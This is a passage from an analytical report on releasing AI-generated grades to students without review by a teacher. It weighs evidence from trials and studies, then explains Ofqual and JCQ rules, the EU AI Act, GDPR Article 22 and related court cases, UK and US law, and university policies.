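The best evidence for release comes from Brazil, where Ferman, Lima and Riva tested two versions of an essay-scoring platform in *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy*. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, the researchers randomly divided 178 public schools, with about 19,000 final-year students, into three groups. In 55 schools, students wrote practice essays for the national college admission exam and got a score out of 1,000, with stock comments, as soon as they submitted. In another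 55, students got a rough five-level estimate at once, then a grade and comments from a human grader about three days later. The other 68 schools didn't have the platform.

The fully automated version and the version with human graders both raised scores on the exam essay by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Students with human graders were more likely to find the comments very useful, but their essays improved no more. Students with the fully automated version wrote 1.6 more practice essays than the comparison group, which averaged 4.9. The state later bought that version, and the programme has reached more than 100,000 students, according to J-PAL's *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students’ writing skills*.

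This is good evidence that students can learn from practice scores that nobody has checked. It is weaker evidence that releasing scores quickly helps, because the students who waited three days for their grade did equally well. The gains may have come from the extra practice or from the conversations that followed it, since students in both groups discussed about 35% more graded essays individually with their teachers.

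The trial also complicates the argument about workload. In the comparison schools, 23% of teachers felt they had far too little time. The figure was 9% in schools with human graders, but hardly different from the comparison schools in those with the fully automated version. J-PAL suggests that teachers with the automated version took on some of the work that human graders did elsewhere.

*ManyClasses 1* tested speed more directly by comparing immediate feedback with feedback delayed by a few days in 38 college classes. The classes had more than 2,000 students, according to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021). The estimated effect on later performance was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any general benefit of speed was tiny. Waiting may even help. In *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge*,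 engineering students who got homework feedback a week late did better on new exam problems about the same concepts, although students preferred immediate feedback.

A wait of a few days therefore seems harmless, but teachers often take longer. One teacher, who writes for the education site Edutopia and insists on reading everything personally, admits that comments for almost 200 students can take weeks. Without automated feedback, Swanson would have marked his 450 assignments as credit or no credit, with no comments, and a student who was practising something wrongly would have carried the mistake into the next unit. For everyday work like this, students may realistically get no feedback unless it is automated.

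Fast feedback also gives students a chance to redo the work, though many don't take it. *Democratizing Writing Support with AI* (Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci) cites a study in which 14,236 secondary students got comments from GPT-4 and a prompt to revise, and 48% changed nothing. In the paper's own data from a free feedback tool, students who revised improved modestly, but there was no control group and a language model scored the improvement.

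A school can send comments immediately, labelled as unreviewed, and hold the grade until a teacher has read the work. This keeps most of the benefit of fast feedback, because students revise in response to comments far more than to a grade.

### Markers who tire and disagree

In *AI no substitute for human judgement?*, Sarpong (2026), a finance academic who has marked 100 exam scripts himself, argues that by about the 40th an examiner has stopped analysing and started using mental shortcuts, so that student gets worse feedback than the fifth did. He gives no measurements and is too confident in calling this "guaranteed", but the unfairness he describes is plausible. Students have no control over where their scripts fall in the pile, and software doesn't get tired as it marks more of them.

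Sarpong goes too far when he calls language models "flawless" at matching facts to a rubric. On AlGhamdi's graphics exam, Claude gave marks for correct definitions that didn't answer the question. Sarpong is also defending better marking rather than automatic release, since he wants the academic to review the AI's critiques and concedes that this might not save much time.

A defender of automatic release could reply that someone reviewing 99 AI drafts will tire too. This is true, but there are less drastic remedies than dropping the review. Examiners can mark fewer scripts at a sitting, or shuffle the pile for each question so that the same student isn't always last.

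Human markers also disagree when they are not tired. In interviews for *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, trained teaching assistants differed over a criterion that required "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution". One expected students to explain why the solution would work, while another was satisfied if they named one. Software might apply a single interpretation to the whole class, so that grades would at least not depend on which of those two assistants marked the work.

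The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* makes this case for the assessment industry. The association, whose members include technology providers, points out that double marking and moderation exist because experts know that people mark inconsistently. It describes a project in which AI marks matched moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of responses, and people marked the responses where the AI's confidence was low. The association doesn't report how often a human examiner would have matched the same benchmark, or how far off the AI marks were when they didn't match. The association, too, calls human oversight "fundamental".

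Disagreement between examiners is a good reason for them to compare their marks and discuss the differences. It doesn't justify relying on one unchecked marker, whether a person or a system.

Ohio State University's *AI and Auto-Grading in Higher Education* adds that, unlike humans, AI systems can be "refined, audited, and improved systematically". This overstates the contrast, since exam boards train examiners and monitor their marking. An audit also needs people to mark a sample of the work, and a school that uses a company's model may not control the system it is auditing. Williamson cites a warning that companies can change their models without notice.

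### Review that changes almost nothing

Defenders of automatic release can also cite the Greek experiment, in which teachers were slower to correct a harsh mark when it was labelled as AI-generated. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the researchers said that keeping a person involved may not stop mistakes. Suppose a teacher approves 198 of 200 suggested grades after a glance at each. The students have waited a week for a review that added almost nothing, and they wrongly believe that somebody checked their work. An immediate score, labelled as not checked by a teacher, might serve them better.

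This is a strong argument against careless review but a less convincing one against review in general, because the Greek teachers did move the harsh marks about halfway to the fair mark. A teacher who has read the essay can also explain its grade, even if the review didn't change it.

Careful review takes effort. Some teaching assistants interviewed for *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* feared that reading and evaluating AI suggestions would add to their mental load, and they wanted to reach their own judgement first. The designers responded partly by leaving each feedback box empty until the teaching assistant chose to insert something, so that accepting a suggestion had to be deliberate.

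A teacher who has no time to check the AI's scores before release could instead return the exercise with automated comments and no grade. This would keep wrong scores out of the student's record.

### One fault in every script

If ten people share the marking of 200 essays, one who misreads the rubric affects about 20 of them, whereas a single system that misreads it can affect all 200. A single system can also make the same error every time it marks a particular student's work. Suppose a student takes eight modules with eight different markers, whose errors are independent and typically about 5 marks. Some marks will be too high and others too low, so the student's average will typically be off by about 1.8 marks (5 ÷ √8). But if the same software marks all eight modules and takes 5 marks off each time for plain sentences, the average will be 5 marks too low, even though the software's error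 on each essay is no larger than a typical human marker's.

In *AI-Assisted Grading in Higher Education*, a white paper from the AI ethics board at California State University Channel Islands, Flores, Cline and colleagues (2026) are especially concerned about neurodivergent students and those whose first language isn't English, because a system may misinterpret unexpected forms of expression. Teachers have biases too, but a student usually has several teachers, so one teacher's bias affects only some of the student's grades.

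An error that an AI scorer repeats across many answers can be easier to correct than a tired examiner's scattered mistakes, as the rescoring in Massachusetts showed, but only if somebody notices it and engineers can trace its cause. A slight preference for long sentences might go unnoticed, and engineers might be unable to trace its cause.

### Reasons that somebody will defend

Swanson writes that when a student asks why he got a grade, the answer "cannot be, 'Because the system said so.'" Flores and colleagues argue that students deserve to know in general terms how they are evaluated, so that they can direct their efforts. A teacher can tell them which system she used and what rubric it had, but not precisely how the model assessed their work.

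One reply is that nobody can see an examiner's reasoning either. Williamson discusses a version of this argument by Zerilli and colleagues, who think critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. She contrasts it with a response from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure. He accepts that a judge may be biased or inconsistent, but argues that courts have procedures to limit the damage, so it is a mistake to compare the machine with one human mind in isolation. Examiners similarly work within a system of training, standardisation and monitoring.

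Maclure's response is right but incomplete. An exam board could monitor software in much the same way, but automatic release still leaves most students without a person who is prepared to defend or change their mark.

### Trust and the wish to be read

Students in England currently expect experts who understand their work to mark their most important exams. Williamson calls this a "legitimate expectation", which can come from an explicit promise or from established practice. Even an accurate system could therefore damage trust. But expectations can change. A university that announces automated marking before students enrol breaks no promise to them, though they may still dislike it.

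Small studies suggest that students accept automated comments more readily than automated grades. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 19 schoolteachers valued the quick comments but distrusted the scores. Their students liked immediate feedback but were sceptical of grading by AI alone. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students thought an autograder was fine for practice but wanted a person to verify marks that counted. Staff on that course already verified similar scores in exams, so the students may have been favouring the arrangement they were used to.

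In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) had 27 computing students compare AI feedback on a final project with the original human feedback. The students' main concerns were that the AI didn't understand the context and wasn't personal enough. These studies had too few participants to show how common such views are.

Better accuracy might not remove the distrust. *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (2021) describes an autograder that was about 90% accurate and determined credit for homework and exams. Students overestimated how often it rejected correct answers, and those who gave higher estimates tended to be less satisfied. A school that wants students to trust its scores may have to publish its error rates as well as reduce them.

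One objection to automatic release is that a person should read each student's work. Staff and students told the University of Cambridge researchers that marking by people is fundamental to the "social contract" between staff and students. Flores and colleagues agree that grading a student's work expresses respect for the time it took, but they note that teaching assistants mark much undergraduate work in the United States. However, when a teaching assistant marks an essay, a person still reads it.

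Some students at Channel Islands also think it hypocritical for staff to use AI to grade while forbidding students to use it to write. The two uses have different purposes. A maths teacher may mark from an answer key that the class isn't allowed to see, because the exercise is meant to show what the class can do. The complaint is stronger when the teacher uses AI to avoid reading the essays, since students can reasonably think the teacher owes them a reading.

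### What teachers learn from marking

Naomi Winstone, an educational psychologist at the University of Surrey, calls the time saved by AI feedback a "false economy". In Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* (2026), she warns that academics could lose their skill in giving feedback and one of their best sources of information about their own teaching. The Edutopia teacher gets such information by starting to read the first class's essays while later classes are still working on the same task, and can change the instructions that afternoon if students have misunderstood them.

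Williamson sees a similar risk for national exams. Many examiners are practising teachers who take what they learn about standards back to their classrooms. If software replaced them, schools would lose that knowledge, and an exam board would have fewer people to call on if the software failed in the middle of the marking season. Training could make up for some of the loss, but a training scheme could easily lose its funding after a few years, whereas exam boards now have to pay teachers to mark because they need the results.

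These are predictions, and nobody seems to have measured the loss. It will probably depend on which tasks teachers hand over. In Brazil, teachers spent less time looking for spelling mistakes and more time discussing students' essays with them, which may have taught the teachers more about their classes. Review before release is only a partial safeguard, because a teacher who reads every essay alongside an AI score still learns about her class but gets less practice at grading unaided.

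### Writing for the software

Students may learn to write in the style the system rewards. Williamson's example is a particularly bland or flowery style that earns marks although the rubric doesn't ask for it. The systems in the Cambridge-led psychology study responded to length, vocabulary and sentence complexity, so a student could have tried to get a higher mark by changing those features.

Students already write to suit whoever grades them, but a teacher may notice elegant padding and mark it down. Williamson cites tests in which scoring engines built on BERT, an early language model, gave unduly high scores to essays with shuffled words and to nonsense written in complex language. Current models may well make fewer of these errors, and a school could check by submitting similar essays.

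Scoring software can affect how students write even if they don't understand it. In *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, some of the students' mistaken theories about how the autograder worked led them to construct their answers badly. Researchers also haven't answered a question that Williamson takes from Bennett and Zhang about how writing changes when the writer knows that the audience can't really understand it.

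A system trained on one year's marks could also keep a subject from changing. If historians come to value a new kind of argument, examiners can adjust their marking, but the software will keep applying the old standards until somebody retrains it.

### Can appeals correct the errors?

Appeals offer an answer to several of these objections. Most students get their results at once, and anyone who thinks a score is wrong can ask a person to read the work and explain the mark. If 20 students out of 200 appeal, the teacher reads 20 essays instead of 200.

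Swanson has found that students are more willing to complain about software than about him. A student will tell him, "The AI got this wrong, I should have full credit," but would never accuse him of the same mistake to his face. If this is true more widely, students may report errors by software that they would have tolerated from a teacher.

This is one teacher's impression, though, from a classroom where students know him and know that he built the tool. Students can easily ask a teacher they know for a second look by blaming the AI. A first-year student who has to fill in a form for a university office may find it much harder to ask.

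Students can easily spot when the software has missed some of their work, as Swanson's did, but they are worse at judging whether an answer deserved its mark. Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied an automated grader on an introductory computing course, where students explained in plain English what a piece of code did. Students whose wrong answers the grader had accepted did worse on similar problems later, largely because they hadn't realised they were wrong. Every student saw model answers after each problem, but many students whose answers were marked right skimmed or skipped them. Stronger students were less likely to notice such errors, possibly because they were more confident in their answers.

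Appeals would catch few of these errors, and students can also appeal scores that are correct. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which students often appealed against an autograder when their answers were incorrect. A teacher could therefore spend much of the time set aside for appeals on correct scores while wrong ones stand. Flores and colleagues point out that students who know little about AI may be less able to challenge its evaluations, so the burden of finding mistakes doesn't fall equally.

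A school could make appealing easier by showing the essay beside the score for each criterion, or by promising that a new mark will never be lower than the old one. The promise would encourage hesitant students, but it would also give everybody a reason to appeal and use up the time that automation saved. Swanson and one of his administrators agreed that a teacher should regrade any contested work by hand, with or without AI. That rule is sensible for the errors students find, but the school still needs another way to look for the rest.

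### How the arguments change with the stakes

The arguments for automatic release differ in strength between a practice exercise, a homework task worth 1% and a final exam, even when the same software scores all three.

| Argument | Ungraded practice | Coursework worth a few marks | Result that decides progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students can act on fast results | Strong, especially if they would otherwise get no feedback | Strong for comments, weaker for the mark | Weak for learning, though early results help students plan |
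| Software saves work | Strong | Fairly strong | Weaker, because the system needs much more testing |
| One fault can reach everyone | Students practise the wrong thing | Small losses add up | Students can lose places |
| Students can appeal | They have little to appeal against | They may not bother for a mark or two | They have good reason to, but a correction may come too late |
| Students will write for the software | They gain little by it | They gain a little | They have a strong incentive |

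Automatic release is easiest to justify for ungraded practice, where a wrong mark doesn't affect a student's record. But undeserved full marks can defeat the purpose of the exercise, because the student may stop working on something she hasn't understood, as happened in the computing course.

Small marking errors in coursework can add up without anyone noticing. Suppose a term has ten homework tasks, each worth 1% of the final result, and the software marks one student 10 percentage points too low every time. Each error takes 0.1 of a mark off the final result, which is hardly worth an appeal. Over the term the student loses a whole mark, which is enough to turn a 70 into a 69 and make the student miss a First.

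For results that decide progression, the choice is usually between software and a paid examiner, so the argument that some feedback is better than none doesn't apply. The savings are also smaller if universities follow the advice of researchers cited by Williamson, who recommend checking an automated marker's performance on each new exam. People must then mark some answers to every new question, which the researchers admit takes away much of the benefit. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marks even in high-stakes exams, given the right safeguards, but concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support a general case. Flores and colleagues also recommend caution in high-stakes assessments, and leave open whether universities should use AI grading for them at all.

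Other arguments depend very little on the stakes. Examiners get just as tired marking homework as marking exams. A student who believes his teacher praised his work is mistaken whether or not the work counts, and Swanson's student was talking about an ordinary assignment. Teachers may lose the most information when the stakes are low, because they can use classwork and homework to discover a misunderstanding in time to teach the topic again. A school that automated only its low-stakes marking would avoid the most damaging errors, but its teachers might not find out what their classes had misunderstood until the exam.

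## What do laws, regulators and universities require?

A teacher in England can release a homework score that nobody has checked without breaking any exam rule, but an exam board that released an unchecked A-level mark would breach its regulator's conditions. The law seldom treats release as a separate step. A grade's legality usually depends on whether a person took part in the marking and how much the result matters to the student, so the history essay's 14 may be lawful as a homework score but unlawful as a final mark.

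### Exam marking in England

Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations, including the boards that run GCSEs and A-levels, the main exams at 16 and 18. Together, these organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year. They have to follow Ofqual's General Conditions of Recognition, and Ofqual can fine those that don't.

In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work doesn't comply with its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained in a policy paper that the rules require a human-based judgement in marking decisions. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), a notice from one of these organisations, cites Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Under that definition, software can't be an assessor, however accurate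 it is.

Ofqual also objected as a precaution, because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the marking unfair. Better evidence could answer this objection but not the one about the definition. Even a system that matched senior examiners on every script would not be a person, so Ofqual would have to rewrite or reinterpret the rule to allow sole marking by AI. It seems willing to consider this, since it asks for more evidence in the paper and doesn't rule out sole marking permanently.

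That evidence was still missing in January 2026, when Ofqual (2026) called AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". In the same week its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. He was content for exam boards to use AI for quality assurance, such as spotting unexpected patterns in an examiner's marks.

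How the rule applies depends on the word "sole". In Williamson's restatement, AI cannot be the only mechanism that determines "a student's mark", which most naturally means that a board has to satisfy the rule for each student. On that reading, if people read 20 of 200 scripts and the software alone marks the other 180, the board has broken the rule 180 times, however good the sample looks. The rule is less clear about what a person must do for each script. The definition of an assessor includes someone who reviews marking, so checking the software's mark might be enough, but the 2024 paper doesn't say how thorough the check has to be.

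### Why answer keys are different

Ofqual didn't intend to stop exam boards from using computers to mark multiple-choice papers, as they have for decades. Its paper uses the government's description of AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous", meaning that a system can go beyond the purpose its designers gave it and make decisions without a person. Computer marking falls outside this description if human experts have clearly set the marking matrices and the system can't move beyond them. Marking a science question whose answer is "oxygen" is plainly outside it, because examiners chose every acceptable spelling beforehand.

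A language model that applies a rubric to an essay clearly falls on the other side. Feature-based engines, like those that US states have used, are harder to place. Such an engine doesn't adapt during the exam season, but no expert decided how much a feature such as sentence length should count towards the mark, so Ofqual's example doesn't clearly cover it. A board that wanted to use one could ask Ofqual's innovation service, which gives views on how new ideas would fit the rules.

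Ofqual published a new version of its paper on 16 July 2026. The introduction now stresses efficiency, productivity and growth, while the old one presented new opportunities alongside new risks. Ofqual's five objectives for its work on AI have not changed: fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. The e-Assessment Association welcomed the update as a sign that the debate had moved from whether to use AI in assessment to how to use it.

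The update changed Ofqual's emphasis but not its rule on marking. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association of teachers of deaf children, includes the assurance that "our regulatory approach remains the same". The assessment company RM, which is adding AI marking to its platform, seems to agree. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* notes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow.

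None of this covers university degrees or homework that doesn't count towards a regulated qualification. The Department for Education's advice on low-stakes marking covers such homework.

### Coursework that teachers mark

Teachers mark some of the work that counts towards GCSEs and A-levels. The most detailed rule for this work is in *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), published by the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards. The document allows a school to let its teachers use AI to help with marking once it has considered data privacy. But a human assessor must review all of the work and decide what mark it deserves, regardless of the AI's output, and that assessor remains responsible for the mark.

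This goes well beyond a ban on sole marking. A teacher who reads the software's comments and the first page of the coursework has taken part in the marking, but hasn't done what JCQ asks. Schools also tell students their coursework marks before sending the marks to the exam board, so that students can request an internal review. The teacher therefore has to finish reading the coursework before the student first sees the mark, and can't wait until the board asks for a sample.

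The permission caused a row in November 2026. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports that Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, called the guidance preposterous. He objected that there is no evidence that general chatbots can mark fairly, that teachers have not been trained to mark with them, and that nothing restricts which ones they use. The first objection is slightly too strong, since Claude came close to the instructor's marks on AlGhamdi's graphics exam, but it is fair for extended writing, which makes up much coursework. JCQ replied that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking, and Ofqual repeated that it can't be the only marker in any regulated assessment.

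Press coverage presented the guidance as new, but JCQ's April 2025 document already allowed teachers to use AI in this way. The addition of the word "primary" is more interesting. If a teacher reads everything but accepts the AI's mark nearly every time, the AI isn't the sole marker, but it may well be the primary one. This could happen often, because reviewers readily accept suggested scores, and it would be hard for an exam board to detect.

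*Using AI with confidence*, the awarding body NCFE's advice for centres that mark vocational work, recommends keeping records of tests that show a system marks accurately, and agreeing on shared prompts so that assessors use it in the same way. It also warns that a marking tool could leak students' data and put a centre in breach of data protection law.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at any level of education, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning. The list has no exception for low stakes, so it covers software that scores practice essays to choose each student's next exercise as well as software that marks a final exam.

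The Act exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that only check work a person has already finished. Its preamble gives the example of a tool that checks a teacher's past grades for departures from the usual pattern. This is close to the quality assurance Bauckham was happy to allow. A vendor whose tool holds each score for a teacher's approval might claim another exemption, for systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment. That claim looks weak if the tool proposes the mark, since a suggested mark can easily influence the teacher's decision.

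The developer of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The institution that uses the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell students that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

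An institution could arguably do all this without anyone reading a particular essay before release. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, where two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Legislators wrote no similar rule for grades. Still, a university that released scores overnight and looked at them only after complaints would struggle to show effective oversight, because nobody could reverse a score until it had taken effect.

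When teachers paste essays into a general chatbot, they are using a system that was not sold for grading, so its developer may not have met the duties that apply to a grading system. Under the Act, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the developer's duties. A school that adopted a general chatbot as its official marker might therefore become responsible for technical documentation and risk management that it cannot provide.

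Students also have a right to an explanation of some decisions that an institution bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the student believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must then explain clearly what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Forwarding the model's comment on the score would be a poor way to do this. The right might cover a student who lost a place on a course, but almost certainly not one who lost two marks on a homework task.

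Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so a student would probably have trouble relying on it before December 2027.

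### When producing a score is a decision

In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. An institution that sends essays to a scoring system is therefore processing personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already regulates.

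Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities count decisions that affect access to education, such as university admissions, as significant. A failed final exam would probably count as significant, but a score on a practice essay would not. A term average that decides which set a pupil joins is less clear, and the answer might depend on how being in the lower set affects the pupil.

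In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and sold the scores to banks. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA for details, and it argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step had counted as the decision, the woman would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, even though the bank couldn't explain the score itself.

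Grading is similar to the SCHUFA case but differs in two ways. SCHUFA worked for itself, while a grading company usually processes essays on a school's instructions, so the school would normally be responsible for both the score and how it was used. A credit score also predicts what someone will do, while a mark assesses something the student has already written. The reasoning in SCHUFA doesn't seem to depend on either difference, so a school that adopts nearly every score can't easily claim that the software only made suggestions.

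The teacher who approves 198 of 200 suggested marks at a glance might take ten minutes, or three seconds per essay. The European guidelines state that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The person has to be able to change the decision, know enough to do so, and consider all the relevant information. This teacher has the authority and the knowledge but hasn't considered the essays, so the law would probably treat the 198 marks as solely automated.

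Suppose a colleague spends ten minutes on each essay and also approves 198, having formed his own view of each one and agreed with the software. The *SCHUFA* ruling shouldn't apply to him, unless a court reads "draws strongly" as covering any score that people usually accept. A school that wants to prove its review is real therefore needs evidence of what its teachers read and how long they took, because the number of scores they changed won't prove it either way.

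The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the student never invokes it. A university in the EU therefore needs an exception before it releases a significant grade automatically. It could rely on the student's explicit consent, a contract that makes the automated decision necessary, or a national law that authorises it. Consent is doubtful when the student fears that refusing will displease the university that awards the degree. Necessity is hard to show when universities have always had people mark essays. Even with an exception, the university must protect students' rights, which normally means letting them obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the result. The GDPR's preamble adds that such automated decisions should not concern a child.

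Students may also be entitled to know how an automated decision was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that the person affected must get an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. A school that uses a language model could find it hard to give such an account, because nobody can fully trace how the model produces a mark.

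Regulators have twice come close to applying these rules to grades, both times in 2020. After the A-level results came out, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office relayed Ofqual's position that the process involved no automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. Nobody tested that claim in court before the government withdrew the grades. The International Baccalaureate had also cancelled its exams and calculated results partly from schools' past performance. Norway's data protection authority went further than the UK regulator and gave notice that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades, which it considered unfair and inaccurate. The notice was provisional, and neither case involved software marking essays. But Norway's approach suggests that a student could challenge an automated grade as inaccurate without proving that no person was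 involved.

### The UK's 2025 changes

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that have applied since February 2026. An organisation may now generally make significant decisions by automated means, but it must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. Stricter rules still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or religious belief, which might matter if a student writes a personal essay about an illness.

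Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If a grade takes effect on Monday and a teacher reads the essay on Thursday because the student complained, the teacher had no part in taking the decision. Her reading is one of the safeguards. An appeals process can therefore make an automated grade lawful in the UK, but the original decision is still solely automated.

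The Act doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, but it requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The three-second approvals would presumably not count as meaningful in the UK either, though the consequences are milder than in the EU. A British university that admitted its grades were solely automated could keep releasing them with the safeguards in place. It would break the law if it wrongly believed its teachers' approvals were meaningful and therefore didn't offer the safeguards.

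Data protection law normally lets people obtain a copy of their personal data, but UK law makes an exception for the answers that candidates write in an exam. Students can ask for the examiner's comments, but those are hard to dispute if they can't see what they wrote. A student who wants the script has to rely on the exam board's or university's own procedures.

### Academic judgement

Courts in most countries are reluctant to hear a student's claim that an essay deserved 18 instead of 14 if the student accepts that the university followed its procedures, because they regard the quality of academic work as a matter for academics.

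In England and Wales, the Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews students' complaints about universities, from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. The adjudicator takes this to mean a judgement for which an academic expert's opinion is essential, and the standard example is the mark for an essay. It can still consider whether the university followed its own rules, whether the procedure was fair and whether anyone was biased. The Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), where it let a student sue her university for breaking its own rules but held that questions of academic judgement were unsuitable for a court.

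The US Supreme Court has given comparable reasons. In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), a medical school had dismissed a student whose clinical work it considered poor. The court held that the Constitution didn't entitle her to a formal hearing, because an academic decision requires "an expert evaluation of cumulative information" and courtroom procedures are badly suited to that. The school had supplied such evaluation through repeated staff reviews of her work and, when she appealed, assessments by seven practising physicians.

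*Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985) concerned another medical student, who was dismissed after failing an important exam. A faculty board had considered his whole record before voting to drop him. The court said that judges should show great respect for the faculty's professional judgement and could override it only if the decision departed so far from academic norms as to show that the people responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment".

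Those words apply directly to automatic release. If a university releases a mark of 14 that nobody has considered, a student can argue that there was no professional judgement for the court to respect. A student in England can make the same argument, because Parliament protected academic judgement on the grounds that academics know more about essays than adjudicators do, and that reason doesn't apply if no academic assessed the essay.

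A university would reply that its academics exercised their judgement when they adopted the system. A court might well refuse to second-guess that choice, just as it would refuse to decide whether an essay or a multiple-choice test is better for examining history. But deferring to the choice of method wouldn't necessarily protect the 14.

No court seems to have settled the point, so a student would probably do better to rely on the university's regulations instead. If these require examiners to mark the work and no examiner did, the complaint is about procedure, and the adjudicator can consider it without judging the essay. The likely remedy would be for an academic to mark the essay, and the student might get 14 again, or 12. A university could also remove the problem by having an academic read the essay as soon as the student complains. It would then have an academic judgement to defend,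 although the academic would have made it during the dispute and knowing the original mark.

### American laws that give the grade to the teacher

Some US states had laws on who decides a school grade long before AI could mark essays. Under California's Education Code, a pupil's course grade is the one "determined by the teacher of the course". That grade is final unless there was a clerical or mechanical mistake, fraud, bad faith or incompetency. A school board must, where practicable, let the teacher explain the grade before ordering a change.

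The legislators presumably wanted to protect teachers from parents and head teachers who press them to raise marks. But the law is poorly suited to automatic release. A teacher whose software released the grade overnight has no reasons of her own to give the board. It's also uncertain whether she "determined" the grade by turning on a setting. If she didn't, the grade may lack the legal finality of other grades. If she did, a pupil might need to show that the software's error was a "mechanical mistake", which probably meant a slip in addition.

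Texas has a similar law. A grade "issued by a classroom teacher" is final unless the district's board of trustees finds it arbitrary, erroneous or inconsistent with the district's grading policy. "Issued" is a looser word than "determined", and a teacher who releases scores automatically has arguably issued them. Neither law covers state tests such as STAAR, whose results don't come from the pupil's teacher.

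Federal law offers less help. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets parents, and students once they turn 18 or enter college, ask schools to correct records that are inaccurate or misleading. Courts have read this narrowly. In *Tarka v. Cunningham* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a student could use the law to contest whether a grade had been recorded accurately, but not whether he should have received a better one. A student whose grade was released automatically could therefore use the law to contest an error in transmitting the score, but probably not the score itself.

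### University policies

The table shows what these rules require of a person before a grade goes out. An institution must comply with the binding rules wherever they apply, but it can change its own policy at any time.

| Rule | Status | What a person must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| Ofqual's conditions | Binding on awarding organisations in England | Contribute to each student's mark; how much is unclear |
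| JCQ's guidance | Exam boards' requirement for schools and colleges | Review all the coursework and decide the mark |
| EU AI Act | Binding law; duties for education start in December 2027 | Oversee the system, with power to override it; no express duty to read each piece of work |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding in the EU now | Take a meaningful part in any significant decision, unless an exception applies |
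| UK data protection law | Binding now | Usually nothing, if the institution provides the safeguards |
| California Education Code | Binding on public schools | Determine the course grade |
| Department for Education advice | Guidance for schools in England | Check the results of AI marking |
| University AI policies | Internal rules or advice | Depends on the university |

University policies at Utah, Minnesota, Birmingham, Melbourne and Singapore Management University all leave the instructor responsible for grades. This gives students someone to complain to and stops lecturers from blaming the software.

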